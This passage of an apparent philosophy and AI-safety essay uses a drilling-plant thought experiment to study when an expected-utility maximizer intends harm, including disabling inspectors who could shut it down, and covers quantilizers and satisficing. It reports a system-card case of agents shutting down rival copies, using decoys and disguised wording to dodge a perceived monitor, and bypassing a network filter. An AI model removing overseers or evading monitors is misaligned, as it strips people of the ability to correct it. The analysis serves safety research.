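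Suppose the drilling agent becomes powerful enough to drill with or without causing the drought, at the same cost. If the government fines the plant for droughts, the agent will avoid the drought, because that raises its total from 85 to 90. If the drought brings extra sales, the agent will cause it, because 95 is more than 90. An agent with enough power therefore causes no harm it would rather avoid, unless it can't separate the harm from something it wants, as in Mooney's example of hardship and virtue. Foresight alone could not have prevented the drought, since the fined agent knew about it all along and drilled anyway.

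When the drought makes no difference to the agent's utility, both ways of drilling are worth 90 and the agent may pick either. Augustine infers that God in some way wishes what God could have prevented but did not. This inference is plausible for a being that cares about evil, but an all-powerful agent indifferent to the town could leave it without water and have no use for the drought.

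## Harm to overseers that also removes an obstacle

In every version of the drilling case so far, nobody in the town could shut the plant down. Now suppose that government inspectors live there and have a 5 per cent chance of shutting the plant down, however it gets its water. A drought would drive them out before they could act, and the agent knows all this. A shutdown would reduce the plant's earnings from 100 to 0.

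If the agent drills, the town dries up, the inspectors leave, and the agent gets 100 − 10 = 90. If it builds the pipeline, the inspectors stay, so its expected utility is 0.95 × 100 − 20 = 75. Doing nothing is still worth 0, so the agent drills. It would have drilled even if the drought had left the inspectors in place, because drilling would then have been worth 0.95 × 100 − 10 = 85.

The drought therefore benefits the agent, although the agent does not need it. As in the bottled-water case, the drought adds 5 to the value of drilling, but here the 5 comes from disabling people whose job is to stop the agent if something goes wrong.

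### Where the tests disagree

To apply the naive test, we check whether the agent would still drill if the drought were going to happen anyway. In that case the inspectors would leave no matter what the agent did, and the pipeline would be worth 80. Drilling would still be worth 90, so the agent would still drill, and the naive test implies that it does not intend the drought.

The outcome-fixing test also considers what happens when we hold several results fixed together.

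| Result held fixed | Pipeline | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75 | 0 |
| Cost of 10 | 85 | −10 |
| Cooling | 75 | 95 |
| Drought | 80 | 0 |
| Cost of 10 and drought | 90 | −10 |

The pipeline is as good as drilling only if we guarantee both the low cost and the drought. Those two outcomes form a minimal set, so the agent intends the drought relative to the pipeline. It does not intend the drought relative to doing nothing, because guaranteeing the cooling alone would make doing nothing the better plan, as in the bottled-water case.

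The comparison with the pipeline is more informative, because the pipeline is the plan that drilling had to beat. Drilling scores 15 higher, with 10 from its lower cost and 5 from the inspectors' departure. Comparing drilling only with doing nothing hides the 5. The safer rule is to compare drilling with every plan the agent scored, and under that rule the agent sought the drought.

This verdict does not require the drought's contribution to reach any minimum size. If the inspectors had only a one-in-a-million chance of shutting the plant, fixing the cost would still leave the pipeline very slightly behind, and the drought would still belong to the minimal set. Judging how much the agent stood to gain from removing its overseers therefore also requires the size of the drought's contribution.

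### Acting because of an effect

Frances Kamm, in *The Doctrine of Triple Effect* (2000), argues that a person can act *because* an action will have some effect without acting *in order to* produce that effect. In her example, a host wants to give a party so that she and her friends can have fun. She wouldn't give it if she had to clean up the mess alone, but she expects her friends to feel indebted to her and help. She gives the party because they will feel indebted, but making them feel indebted is not one of her aims.

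The doctrine of double effect deals with an intended good and a foreseen harm. Kamm's doctrine of triple effect adds a third category, effects that an agent relies on in deciding to act but does not aim at. It can permit some harms in this category even though intending them would be wrong.

Kamm applies the doctrine to the looping trolley. She thinks the bystander can pull the lever because the trolley will hit the man on the loop, without pulling it in order to hit him. Pulling the lever creates a new problem, since without the collision the trolley would come round and hit the five from the other direction. The collision solves that problem, just as the friends' help solves the problem the party creates.

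The outcome-fixing test gives the same result as Kamm's view of the party. Suppose the fun is worth 10 to the host and cleaning up alone is worth −12. The party is then worth 10 with help and −2 without it, and having no party is worth 0. If she were going to have the fun anyway, giving no party would also be worth 10, so the fun is a minimal set. If her friends were going to feel indebted anyway, giving no party would still be worth 0, because there would be nothing to clean up. She therefore intends the fun but not the indebtedness.

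Kamm disagrees with the test's implication that the bystander in the trolley case intends the collision. She could reply that it makes little sense to guarantee the collision when nobody pulls the lever, since a trolley that stays on the main track reaches the five before it reaches the man.

The drilling agent differs from the host in two ways. It would have drilled without the benefit, and drilling did not create the problem that the drought solved, because the inspectors threatened the pipeline too. To put a maximizer in the host's position, suppose that the inspectors care only about groundwater. They would have a 50 per cent chance of shutting down a plant that drilled but would leave a plant with a pipeline alone. As before, the drought would drive them out in time.

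Drilling is now worth 90 with the drought, but it would be worth only 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 if the inspectors stayed. The pipeline is worth 80, so the agent drills only because the drought will remove the inspectors. But fixing the low cost alone raises the pipeline's value to 90, which matches drilling, so the minimal set does not include the drought. The drought is also not in a minimal set when we compare drilling with doing nothing, because free cooling would make doing nothing worth 100. On the outcome-fixing test, the agent therefore does not intend the drought, whichever alternatives we choose.

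A maximizer can therefore act because of a harm without intending it, at least as the test defines intention. This should worry anyone who hopes to protect overseers with the test. An agent could choose a plan only because it disables the people who would object, and the test would not flag the harm.

An evaluator can catch this case by also asking what the agent would do if the harm could not happen. If the inspectors were certain to stay, the agent would build the pipeline, because 80 is more than 40. But an evaluator who asked only this would miss the agent's interest in the drought when the inspectors have a 5 per cent chance of shutting any plant, because the agent would then drill whether or not the harm could happen. An evaluator needs to try both guaranteeing the harm and preventing it, because they reveal different kinds of dependence.

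Kamm's distinction also concerns what an agent is prepared to do next. If the host aimed to make her friends feel indebted, she would have a reason to look for ways to do so. But she acts only on the expectation that they will feel indebted, so she need not be ready to do anything extra to make it happen.

The maximizer has no such restraint. Suppose the drought will come too slowly to drive the inspectors out, but the agent can frighten them away with a false chemical alarm that subtracts 3 from the plan's value. Drilling and raising the alarm is worth 87 and the pipeline is worth 80, so the agent raises the alarm. It would do so if the alarm subtracted anything less than 10. A maximizer's plan can have the same structure as the host's, but if the maximizer's utility function gives no weight to the inspectors, nothing stops it from producing the effect on purpose when the effect doesn't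 occur by itself.

### Obstacles and opportunities

Bottled-water customers are useful to the agent, while inspectors are in its way. Quinn draws a similar distinction within direct agency, where an agent harms people by deliberately involving them in its plans. Harm is *opportunistic* when the agent inflicts it because it benefits from the victim's presence or involvement, as with the terror bomber, who needs civilians to attack. Harm is *eliminative* when the agent inflicts it because the victim is in its way. An example is the explorers who blow up the man stuck in the mouth of the cave, since they would have been better off if he had never come.

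Quinn thinks opportunistic harm is harder to justify than harm that removes an obstacle. His general complaint about direct agency is that it treats victims as available for the agent's purposes. That complaint fits an agent who exploits a victim better than one who removes a victim who is in the way, because the agent who removes an obstacle gains nothing they wouldn't have had if the victim had been somewhere else.

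For a maximizer, we can express this difference by calculating what drilling would be worth if the town's water kept running, and what it would be worth if nobody had ever lived there. In the version below, inspectors again have a 5 per cent chance of shutting any plant.

| Version | Taps run dry | Taps keep running | Nobody lives there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Bottled water | 95 | 90 | 90 |
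| Inspectors | 90 | 85 | 90 |

In the original case, the agent does equally well whether or not the residents are there and whether or not they have water. In the bottled-water case, it does best when there are thirsty residents, so the harm is opportunistic. In the inspector case, drying up the town recovers the 5 that the agent loses when inspectors are present, but leaves it no better off than if the town had been empty, so the harm is eliminative.

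But only the inspectors are obstacles. If the taps in their street could run dry without the taps elsewhere doing so, the causal model needs separate variables for the two groups of taps. The low cost and the inspectors' dry taps then form a minimal set without the dry taps elsewhere. The same wells can therefore do eliminative harm to the inspectors and incidental harm to residents of other streets. If a second site offered equally cheap water and dried up only the inspectors' street, the agent would be indifferent between the sites.

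Quinn's ranking offers little reassurance about overseers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his account also counts typical self-defence as direct agency, so it cannot explain why killing an attacker may be permissible. A natural explanation is that the attacker has no right to pose the threat. This doesn't apply to the inspectors, who are entitled to shut the plant, and removing them also harms whoever they were protecting.

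An agent also has different reasons for restraint in opportunistic and eliminative harm. An agent that sells water to thirsty people loses money if they die or move away, whereas an agent that wants inspectors out of the way loses nothing by harming them more than it needs to. Eliminative harm could therefore be more dangerous for victims, although opportunistic harm may well show them greater disrespect.

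### If the inspectors stay

Suppose the inspectors move into a hotel with its own water tank and stay in the town. The agent's next action depends on whether the benefit of their departure was merely welcome, contributed to its choice, or decided it.

A *welcome* benefit pleases the agent, or would please it, but had no influence on its choice. Imagine an agent whose model leaves out the inspectors. It values drilling at 90 and the pipeline at 80, so it drills. The agent would benefit if the inspectors left, but it did not choose drilling for that reason. If they stay, it carries on as before, because it never expected them to leave. Once it learns what they can do, however, it has a reason to want them gone.

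People can sometimes know about a benefit without making it one of their reasons for acting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a defence of double effect by Lawrence Masek (2010), who interprets intention as strictly as possible but distinguishes side effects that motivate an agent from those that do not. A bare maximizer counts every benefit it predicts in favour of an action, so only a benefit it failed to predict can be welcome without being a reason for its action.

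The 5 per cent case involves a *contributing* benefit, which counts in favour of the plan but does not change which plan the agent chooses. If the inspectors stay, the agent still drills, since 85 is more than 75. But removing them some other way is worth 5 to it, so it would raise the false chemical alarm at a loss of 3, or contaminate the hotel's tank at any loss below 5. An observer who only checked whether the agent went on drilling would not detect this incentive.

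A benefit is *decisive* if the agent would have chosen differently without it. Suppose the wells cost 23 instead of 10, and the inspectors again have a 5 per cent chance of shutting any plant. Drilling is worth 77 if the inspectors leave and 72 if they stay, while the pipeline is worth 75, so the benefit of their leaving is decisive. If the agent finds out about the hotel in time, it builds the pipeline, and the town keeps its water.

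The inspectors are still not safe if the agent switches to the pipeline. They can shut down a plant with a pipeline too, so getting rid of them remains worth 5. Building the pipeline and raising the alarm is worth 100 − 20 − 3 = 77, compared with 75 for building it and leaving them alone. But if the inspectors object only to wells, they no longer threaten the agent once it has switched to the pipeline, and it has no reason to interfere with them.

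The agent's response also depends on when it learns about the hotel. If it has already paid 23 for the wells, it can't get the money back. Using them costs nothing more, while a pipeline would cost another 20, so the agent keeps pumping, even though the inspectors' departure was decisive when it chose to drill. Someone who watched only this late response could wrongly conclude that the departure never mattered to the agent's choice.

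The hotel example also suggests a way to protect overseers without changing what the agent maximizes. If the inspectors can shut the plant from anywhere, a drought that drives them out of town no longer raises the agent's expected utility. The 5 per cent risk of a shutdown remains, however, and the agent may look for another way to remove it.

### Agents that shut down rival agents

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes a less serious case of AI agents removing obstacles. A group of Mythos 5 agents at the company was supposed to be solving mathematics problems. The system that launched them sometimes accidentally put several in the same workspace, where they had to share files, tools and a limit on how often they could call an outside service. Many of the agents shut down the programs of other agents in their workspace and tried to stop others from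 shutting down theirs. Some gave their programs misleading names, launched decoys, or left scripts running in the background to shut down duplicates.

The scripts are the best evidence that the shutdowns were not a by-product. An agent trying to remove a rival would have reason to keep looking for more rivals to shut down, but an agent that accidentally disrupted one while tidying its files would not. If the aim was to free up shared resources, the harm was eliminative, because an agent with the workspace to itself would have had no use for a rival.

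But the incident doesn't establish that this was the aim. Some agents may have shut down others to protect themselves, and some may have taken the duplicates for leftover programs that needed clearing up. An experimenter could test these explanations by keeping the agents in one workspace but giving each its own generous allowance of resources. If the shutdowns stopped, competition for resources would be the most likely reason. If an agent attacked only rivals that had attacked it, self-protection would be more likely. The system card reports a single incident of this kind, which Anthropic came across while monitoring its internal use, so there was no such comparison. We also don't know whether the agents were choosing anything like the plan with the highest expected utility.

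The victims were also other copies of the model, not people or overseers. The closest connection to oversight is that some agents decided to use what they called a "disguised vocabulary" because they mistakenly thought an automated safeguard was scanning their reasoning for keywords and shutting them down. They were actually dealing with their rivals, but since intention depends on the agent's own model of its situation, they were still trying to get round what they took to be a monitor.

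Anthropic reports another case in which the obstacle was a safeguard. A Mythos 5 agent bypassed a network filter that was blocking content it wanted, and acknowledged in its reasoning that this could count as evading security controls. Bypassing the filter was a means to the agent's task, but it did not require harming anyone. The monitoring that found this case detected attempts to get round restrictions in less than 0.01 per cent of the model outputs it covered, and no long-term strategic deception.

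Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) judged the expected harm from known misalignment in the company's models to be low. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) objects in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's main misalignment scenario concentrates on AI that does damage on purpose and pays too little attention to AI that does incidental damage while pursuing something else. He points to failures at OpenAI that led to a hack of the AI company Hugging Face. In his view, most of the harm there was incidental, including damage to the training process and so, in effect, to safety research.

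If he is right, looking only for agents that benefit from disabling their overseers would miss part of the danger. Suppose the town's inspectors had authority only over a different company's plant. The drilling agent would gain nothing by driving them out, but its wells would still dry up their taps, and the other plant would lose its inspectors.

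## How picking the best plan magnifies small benefits from harm

With a 5 per cent risk of shutdown, driving the inspectors out of town was worth 5 to the agent, but drilling already led the pipeline by 10 because it was cheaper. When the plans are closer in value, a far smaller benefit can settle the choice, because a maximizer picks the plan with the larger total whether it leads by half a unit or by 50.

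### A lead of half a unit

Suppose that the wells and the pipeline both cost 15, and that the inspectors have only a 0.5 per cent chance of shutting the plant, however it gets its water. As before, a drought would drive the inspectors out before they could shut it. Drilling is worth 100 − 15 = 85 and the pipeline is worth 0.995 × 100 − 15 = 84.5, so the agent drills and dries up a town for a benefit of 0.5.

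If the inspectors were certain to stay, the two plans would tie at 84.5 and the agent could pick either. If the pipeline cost slightly less, say 14.8, it would be worth 84.7. That is more than drilling is worth without the benefit from the harm but less than drilling is worth with it, so the agent would choose drilling only because of that benefit.

The table applies the outcome-fixing test to the version in which both plans cost 15.

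| Result held fixed | Pipeline | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5 | 0 |
| Cost of 15 | 84.5 | −15 |
| Cooling | 84.5 | 99.5 |
| Drought | 85 | 0 |

When drilling is compared with the pipeline, the drought is a minimal set on its own, because guaranteeing it removes drilling's entire lead. With the 5 per cent risk, the drought belonged to a minimal set only together with the low cost. When drilling is compared with doing nothing, guaranteeing the cooling is enough and the drought is in no minimal set, so the verdict again depends on the reference set.

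### Searching through many plans

Near ties like this one become common when an agent compares many plans. Suppose an agent has *m* harmless plans and *m* harmful ones. Each plan has a base value drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and each harmful plan gets a small bonus *b* because the harm is useful. The agent picks the plan with the highest total.

The best of *m* such values usually falls short of 1 by about 1/*m*. A harmless plan wins only if the best harmful plan falls short by at least *b* more than the best harmless plan does. There is an even chance that the harmful group has the larger shortfall, and when it does, the difference exceeds *b* with a probability of about *e^(−mb)*. The chance that the winner is harmful is therefore about

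$$1 - \tfrac{1}{2}e^{-mb}$$

With a bonus of 0.01, this is 55 per cent for ten plans of each kind, 82 per cent for 100, and over 99.9 per cent for 1,000. With 1,000 plans of each kind, the best ones are typically about 0.001 apart or less, so the bonus is many times the usual gap.

This result depends on base values having a ceiling of 1, which makes the best plans crowd together just below it. If base values instead follow an exponential distribution with rate 1, there is no ceiling, and plans become about 2.7 times rarer with each extra unit of value. A longer search then finds better plans, but the gaps between the best ones stay about the same. The chance that the chosen plan is harmful stays near 1/(1 + *e^(−b)*), or about 50.25 per cent, however large *m* is.

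With a normal distribution (a bell curve), the chance does rise with *m*, but extremely slowly. If the standard deviation is 1 and the bonus is still 0.01, the chance reaches 75 per cent only when *m* has more than 2,600 digits.

| Base values | Typical gap between the best two of *n* plans | *m* = 10 | *m* = 100 | *m* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | about 1/*n* | 55% | 82% | over 99.9% |
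| Normal | about 1/√(2 ln *n*) | 50.5% | 50.7% | 50.9% |
| Exponential | 1 | 50.3% | 50.3% | 50.3% |

The gaps in the table come from economics. *The Impact of Competition on Prices with Numerous Firms* (Gabaix, Laibson and colleagues, 2016) examines how much a firm can charge above cost when each customer has random tastes. This markup depends on how far a customer's favourite product is ahead of the next best, which is the same gap that a bonus for harm has to overcome. With normally distributed tastes, going from 10 firms to 1,000 only halves the markup. For some distributions with very long tails, such as the Pareto distribution, the gap grows with the number of firms. If the values of plans followed such a distribution, comparing more plans would make a fixed bonus matter less.

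How much maximizing magnifies a small benefit from harm depends on how close the best plans are in expected utility. Having many plans to choose from does not guarantee that the best ones are close.

The calculation also assumes that the plans' values are independent, but for many real plans they are not. If every harmless plan has a harmful version that is otherwise identical, the harmful version of the best harmless plan always has a higher value than the original, whatever the distribution and however small the bonus. This happens whenever harm is an adjustable detail, as when two well sites cost the same and only one would dry up the inspectors' street.

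A long run of harmful winners doesn't prove that the bonus from harm decided every search. With 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless plans and uniformly distributed values, a harmful plan almost always wins, but in about half of all searches the best harmful plan would have won without its bonus. If harmful plans outnumbered harmless ones by 99 to 1, a harmful plan would win 99 per cent of the time with no bonus.

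The bonus may also be a scoring error. In best-of-*n* sampling, a language model produces *n* answers and a scorer selects the one it rates highest. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) points out that keeping high-scoring outputs can be enough to select for the scorer's errors, even if nothing in the system represents those errors. Optimizing prompts by score carries the same risk. In one production system, a revised prompt raised the pass rate given by an AI judge from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent by using vocabulary the judge rated highly, but the system's precision at identifying defects stayed the same. Similarly, if a scorer slightly overrates harmful plans, a search can favour them even though the harm benefits nobody.

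### When harm carries a small cost

Picking the best plan also magnifies small penalties. In the near tie, a penalty of 0.6 for causing a drought would lower the value of drilling to 84.4, and the agent would build the pipeline instead. In the basic example, where drilling led by 10, the penalty would have to exceed 10 to change the agent's choice.

In the search with uniform values, replacing the bonus of 0.01 with a penalty of 0.01 reverses the percentages. A harmful plan then wins 45 per cent of the time with ten plans of each kind, 18 per cent with 100, and about 0.002 per cent with 1,000. A very slight aversion to harm can therefore prevent nearly all of it, provided that there are many good harmless substitutes and the utility function includes the harm. With exponential values, the same aversion hardly helps, and a harmful plan still wins 49.75 per cent of the time.

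A cost can also fail if harmful plans vary more in value than harmless ones. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-*n* sampling as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring incorrect one. If both kinds of answer have normally distributed scores with the same spread, the kind with the higher average eventually wins. If the spreads differ, the kind with the wider spread eventually wins, even if its average is lower. The crossover comes at roughly

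$$n^{\star} = \exp\!\left(\frac{(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2}{2(\sigma_1-\sigma_2)^2}\right)$$

where the two averages are *μ₁* and *μ₂* and the two standard deviations are *σ₁* and *σ₂*.

The same mathematics applies to plans. Suppose a penalty makes harmful plans worth 1 less than harmless ones on average, but the standard deviation is 1.25 for harmful plans and 1 for harmless ones. The formula gives a crossover at *e*⁸, or about 3,000 plans. In a small search, the penalty usually keeps a harmful plan from winning. In a much larger one, the winner is probably harmful, because the best harmful plans are good enough to win despite the penalty. A designer who tested the agent only on small searches could easily miss this.

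### Rules that do not take the maximum

A simple alternative is to choose at random but favour plans with higher utility. Suppose an agent picks each plan with probability proportional to *e* raised to the power of the plan's utility. In the near tie, it would drill about 62 per cent of the time, but if drilling had a utility 10 higher, it would drill almost every time. A small benefit would then only slightly change how often the agent picks a plan.

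*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests such a rule, soft selection, on AI models that control robots. Without selection, the robots completed 43.8 per cent of their tasks safely. Soft selection among 75 candidates raised this by about 8 to 9 percentage points at the better settings. Very soft selection lost most of the gain because it discarded useful information in the scores, and no single setting was best on every measure. The paper concludes that soft selection is only a modest remedy.

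*Satisficing* means accepting any plan whose expected utility reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 80, drilling and the pipeline both qualify. If the agent takes the first qualifying plan it finds, the half-unit benefit does not affect the choice. But with a threshold of 84.8, only drilling qualifies, and the harm again determines the choice.

Satisficing also does not specify how to choose among the plans that qualify. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) proposes agents that aim for an expected value within a target range, then use safety and performance criteria to choose how to reach it. An agent that aimed for an expected value between 80 and 86, and then preferred plans that affected fewer people, would build the pipeline.

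Capping the utility function at 80 is a different proposal, and it doesn't solve the problem. Drilling would be worth 80 for certain. The pipeline would be worth 80 with a probability of 0.995 and −15 otherwise, for an expected value of 79.525. The agent would still drill, because it gains from making a good outcome more certain even when the cap removes any gain from a better one.

Even a true satisficer might not remain one. Armstrong (2011) argues in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* that a satisficer that can modify itself can easily reach its threshold by turning itself into a maximizer. A reader's comment on the post gives an example. Sally wants an expected 9 paperclips and enters a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8. If she wins, the host offers her 9, but she gets 10 if she refuses them. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so her expected total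 is only 8.5. She can raise it to 9 and meet her target by becoming a maximizer, because she would then hold out for the 10. Another commenter replies that Sally wouldn't have to rewrite herself if she chose a strategy for the whole game instead of one move at a time, but she would then be acting like a maximizer anyway.

Jessica Taylor's *quantilizers* limit how strongly selection can favour any plan. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, such as those a human would probably take. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction *q*, and picks one at random in proportion to its original probability. Actions tied at the cut-off share the remaining probability in proportion to the base distribution, as *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) sets out.

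Suppose human engineers who had to cool the plant would build the pipeline 99 times in 100 and drill once. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 picks at random from the 10 top-ranked cases, which are the one where they drill and nine where they build the pipeline. It therefore drills 10 per cent of the time, whereas a maximizer always drills. With *q* = 0.01, the quantilizer always drills too.

In general, a quantilizer multiplies the probability of any action by at most 1/*q*. Let *γ* be the base distribution, *Q* the quantilizer's choice, and *c* any cost that is never negative. Then

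$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[c] \le \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\gamma}[c]$$

A 0.1-quantilizer's expected cost is at most 10 times that of the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer's is at most 100 times (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *New paper*, 2015). Taylor also proved that quantilizing achieves the highest expected utility of any rule that meets this limit.

The limit holds for every non-negative cost, including harm that benefits the agent, so a designer can use it without working out which harms the agent seeks. But the limit is only as good as the base distribution. If the engineers would have drilled one time in ten, even a 0.1-quantilizer would always drill.

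Best-of-*n* sampling has a similar limit: its expected harm is at most *n* times that of a single sample, since its answer is one of *n* samples. This limit loosens as *n* grows, whereas a quantilizer's limit stays the same however many plans there are, because *q* is fixed. In the uniform search with a bonus of 0.01, a 0.1-quantilizer would choose a harmful plan about 52.5 per cent of the time and a 0.01-quantilizer about 75 per cent, even with an enormous number of plans.

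*When to use quantilization* (Carey, 2019) examines what the guarantee assumes about value that the utility function leaves out. The guarantee requires the average hidden loss under the base distribution to be limited, and quantilizing suits cases where actions can be much worse than they look but not much better. If actions could also have unlimited hidden benefits, a quantilizer might discard the actions that made the base distribution good on balance, and only imitating the base distribution would keep a guarantee. If every action's hidden loss were below a fixed limit, always picking the best-scoring action would carry a guarantee too, and quantilizing would have no special advantage. Carey thinks fully general tasks probably allow unlimited hidden gains and losses, and considers it an open question whether realistic tasks meet the conditions for quantilizing.

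Repeated choices weaken the protection. If an agent makes three separate choices with *q* = 0.1, a particular combination of actions can become 1,000 times as likely as under the base distribution. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games, but suggests they may avoid the trap Armstrong describes, because a quantilizer is unlikely to hand its decisions to a maximizer if doing so is very improbable under the base distribution.

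### Does half a unit count as a reason?

In the near tie, the harm contributes 0.5 of drilling's total of 85, or about 0.6 per cent. It can seem misleading to say that the agent drilled because of such a small contribution.

But only differences between utilities matter to a maximizer, so the 0.6 per cent has a fixed meaning only as a share of drilling's lead over doing nothing. The harm supplies all of drilling's lead over the pipeline.

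These figures apply to different comparisons. The cooling almost entirely explains why the agent drilled rather than did nothing, and the harm explains why it drilled rather than built the pipeline. *Contrastive Intentions* compares this kind of partial answer to being able to tell that a man is George Bush and not Janet Jackson, but not whether he is Bush or Will Ferrell, a comedian known for impersonating him.

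People explain their own choices in the same way. Suppose a driver has two equally quick routes to work and takes the one with puddles because he slightly enjoys splashing pedestrians. He is driving to get to work, but he chose that road for the splashing. Nobody would excuse him just because he values his job far more than the splashing. If anything, soaking people seems worse when he gets so little out of it.

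A plan can lead narrowly even when the reasons behind its lead are large. In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's example, a man saves George and spares his new shoes instead of saving Tom and Jim. He values the first option at 9 and the second at 8.5, a difference of only 0.5. But he values the shoes at 10.5, more than the 10 he assigns to a person's life, so they just outweigh the second life he could have saved. The totals alone don't show how much the shoes matter to him.

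The size of the benefit also limits what the agent will give up for it. With the 5 per cent risk, the agent would have raised a false chemical alarm at a loss of 3 if the inspectors had stayed in town. In the near tie, it would give up at most 0.5 to remove them, so it would not raise that alarm. A subsidy of slightly more than 0.5 for the pipeline would save the town's water, although the agent would still frighten the inspectors away if it could do so at a loss of less than 0.5.

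## Taking resources that people depend on

The drilling agent's wells dry up the town's supply because the plant and the town draw on the same groundwater. The agent gains the same water that people lose, which makes it harder to say that it wants the gain and merely accepts the loss.

The best-known statement of this worry is in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008). He wrote that an AI need not hate people to destroy them, because their bodies contain atoms it could use for something else. Bostrom (1999) made the same point earlier in a mailing-list message, *RE: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*. He was answering a writer who couldn't imagine a superintelligent machine caring about its supply of atoms, and he replied that we could all be dead if the machine were even slightly better off with our atoms than without them.

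The remark describes both indifference, which is a fact about the agent's utility function, and use, which is a fact about its plan. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, divide the universe into regions and add up an agent's utility across them. They call the agent indifferent to a region if every state of that region gives it the same utility. Anything it does there is then "purely instrumental", because it can only be gathering resources to use elsewhere. So if an agent that is indifferent to people has a reason for taking the resources they depend on, the taking is a means rather than a side effect. Yudkowsky's later wording, which Caplan (2016) quotes, is also about use, because it refers to the opportunity cost of leaving people alive. Neither version settles whether the harm to people is a means as well.

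### By-products, diversion and denial

An agent can leave people without a resource in at least three ways. It can destroy the resource as a by-product, as when waste heat from the plant warms a river and kills the fish that the town eats. It can divert the resource to its own use, as with the wells. It can also deny people the resource so that they can't interfere. For example, if a crew in the town could switch the plant off but can't work without water, the agent might drain their reservoir to stop them.

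| | Means | What follows | If the agent gets an equal supply elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| By-product | Running the plant | The river warms and the fish die | No change, since it never needed the fish |
| Diversion | Having the groundwater | The taps run dry | The harm may stop, if the agent needs only a fixed amount |
| Denial | The crew's lack of water | Other users of the reservoir go short | No change, since it never needed the water |

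Only denial requires anyone to go without, and it is a form of eliminative harm, since the crew are in the agent's way.

Relief for the town gives less clear evidence here than it did before. The original drilling agent ignores the government's water trucks because it already has all the water it can use. An agent that could always use more would seize the trucks, and from outside this would look like an attempt to deny the town water. If the water came in small bottles that were not worth the plant's effort to open, an agent that only wanted water would let them through, but one that wanted the crew to stop work would still block them.

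People who agree that an indifferent AI would be deadly can still disagree about whether the deaths would result from diverted resources or from harmful by-products. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares imagines an AI that encloses the sun to collect its energy, diverting sunlight from the Earth, which then freezes. In a comment on the post, Paul Christiano finds it more plausible that the by-products of rapid industrialization would wreck the climate. He guesses that keeping the Earth livable would delay an AI by closer to a month than a year. Slowing down would prevent the climate damage but would not restore the diverted sunlight.

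### Why neglect leads to taking

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives conditions under which an agent endangers things that its objective leaves out, such as the town's water. Without such conditions, an agent with no interest in the water might leave it alone.

The model represents the state of the world as a list of *L* attributes that people care about, *s* = (*s₁*, …, *s_L*). People's utility *U(s)* increases with every attribute. Possible states must satisfy a shared limit, *C(s)* ≤ 0, and *C* also increases with every attribute, so raising any attribute uses up part of what the limit allows. Each attribute *i* has a minimum value *b_i*. The agent's utility function depends on fewer than *L* of the attributes and increases with each of those. Both utility functions and *C* are continuous, and the agent eventually reaches the highest utility, by its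 own function, that the limit allows.

If the world settles into a final state *s\**, then every attribute *k* that the agent's objective leaves out ends at its minimum:

$$s^*_k = b_k$$

The proof takes one step. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the agent could lower it a little and use the room this frees under the limit to raise an attribute that it counts. The agent's utility would rise, so the world could not yet have settled.

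For an example with two attributes, suppose 10 units of groundwater can be split between computing, *x*, and the town, *y*. Neither can be negative, and *x* + *y* can't exceed 10. People value both, with a utility of √*x* + √*y*. The agent values only computing, so its utility is *x*.

| Computing | Town's water | People's utility | Agent's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4.24 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 | 5 |
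| 9 | 1 | 4.00 | 9 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 10 |

At first people gain from the agent's work, because they have little computing and plenty of water. Once the two are evenly split, further work makes people worse off, but the agent continues to the last unit of water. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find the same gain followed by loss in a simulated recommender system whose designers care about four things but reward it only for advertising revenue and the quality of engagement. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) accordingly lists their paper among works on limiting how hard a system optimizes.

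The first theorem doesn't establish how bad the final state is. Here the loss is modest, because the town's water can't fall below 0 and people still value the computing. A second theorem covers unlimited losses. Suppose that, for any level of utility, moving far enough in any direction always leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than that level. (Formally, for every level, the possible states with at least that much utility form a compact set.) Then optimizing an incomplete objective eventually pushes people's utility down to any chosen level, however low, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that if the condition fails, the guarantee doesn't hold for at least one incomplete objective.

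The theorem depends on the shared limit. If the town's water came from its own aquifer that the plant couldn't reach, the agent would gain nothing by lowering *y*, and the theorem would not apply. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that everything people value competes for the same limited resources. That seems about right for energy, land and matter over a long enough period, but much less so for a small system with a narrow task.

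The model permits destruction as well as diversion. From the first row of the table, an agent could move to 2.01 units of computing and no water for the town. Its utility would rise by 0.01, while people's would fall from 4.24 to 1.42. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if an agent might behave like this, switching it off immediately gives the best worst-case outcome. They therefore also consider an "efficient" agent, which lowers an omitted attribute only to raise the ones it counts. People can benefit from an efficient agent by having it pursue whatever they currently care about most, then changing its objective or stopping it before the losses outweigh the gains. In the example, that means stopping at 5 units each. Diversion is easier to manage than destruction in this respect, because one thing people value increases as another decreases.

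### Variables that the objective leaves out

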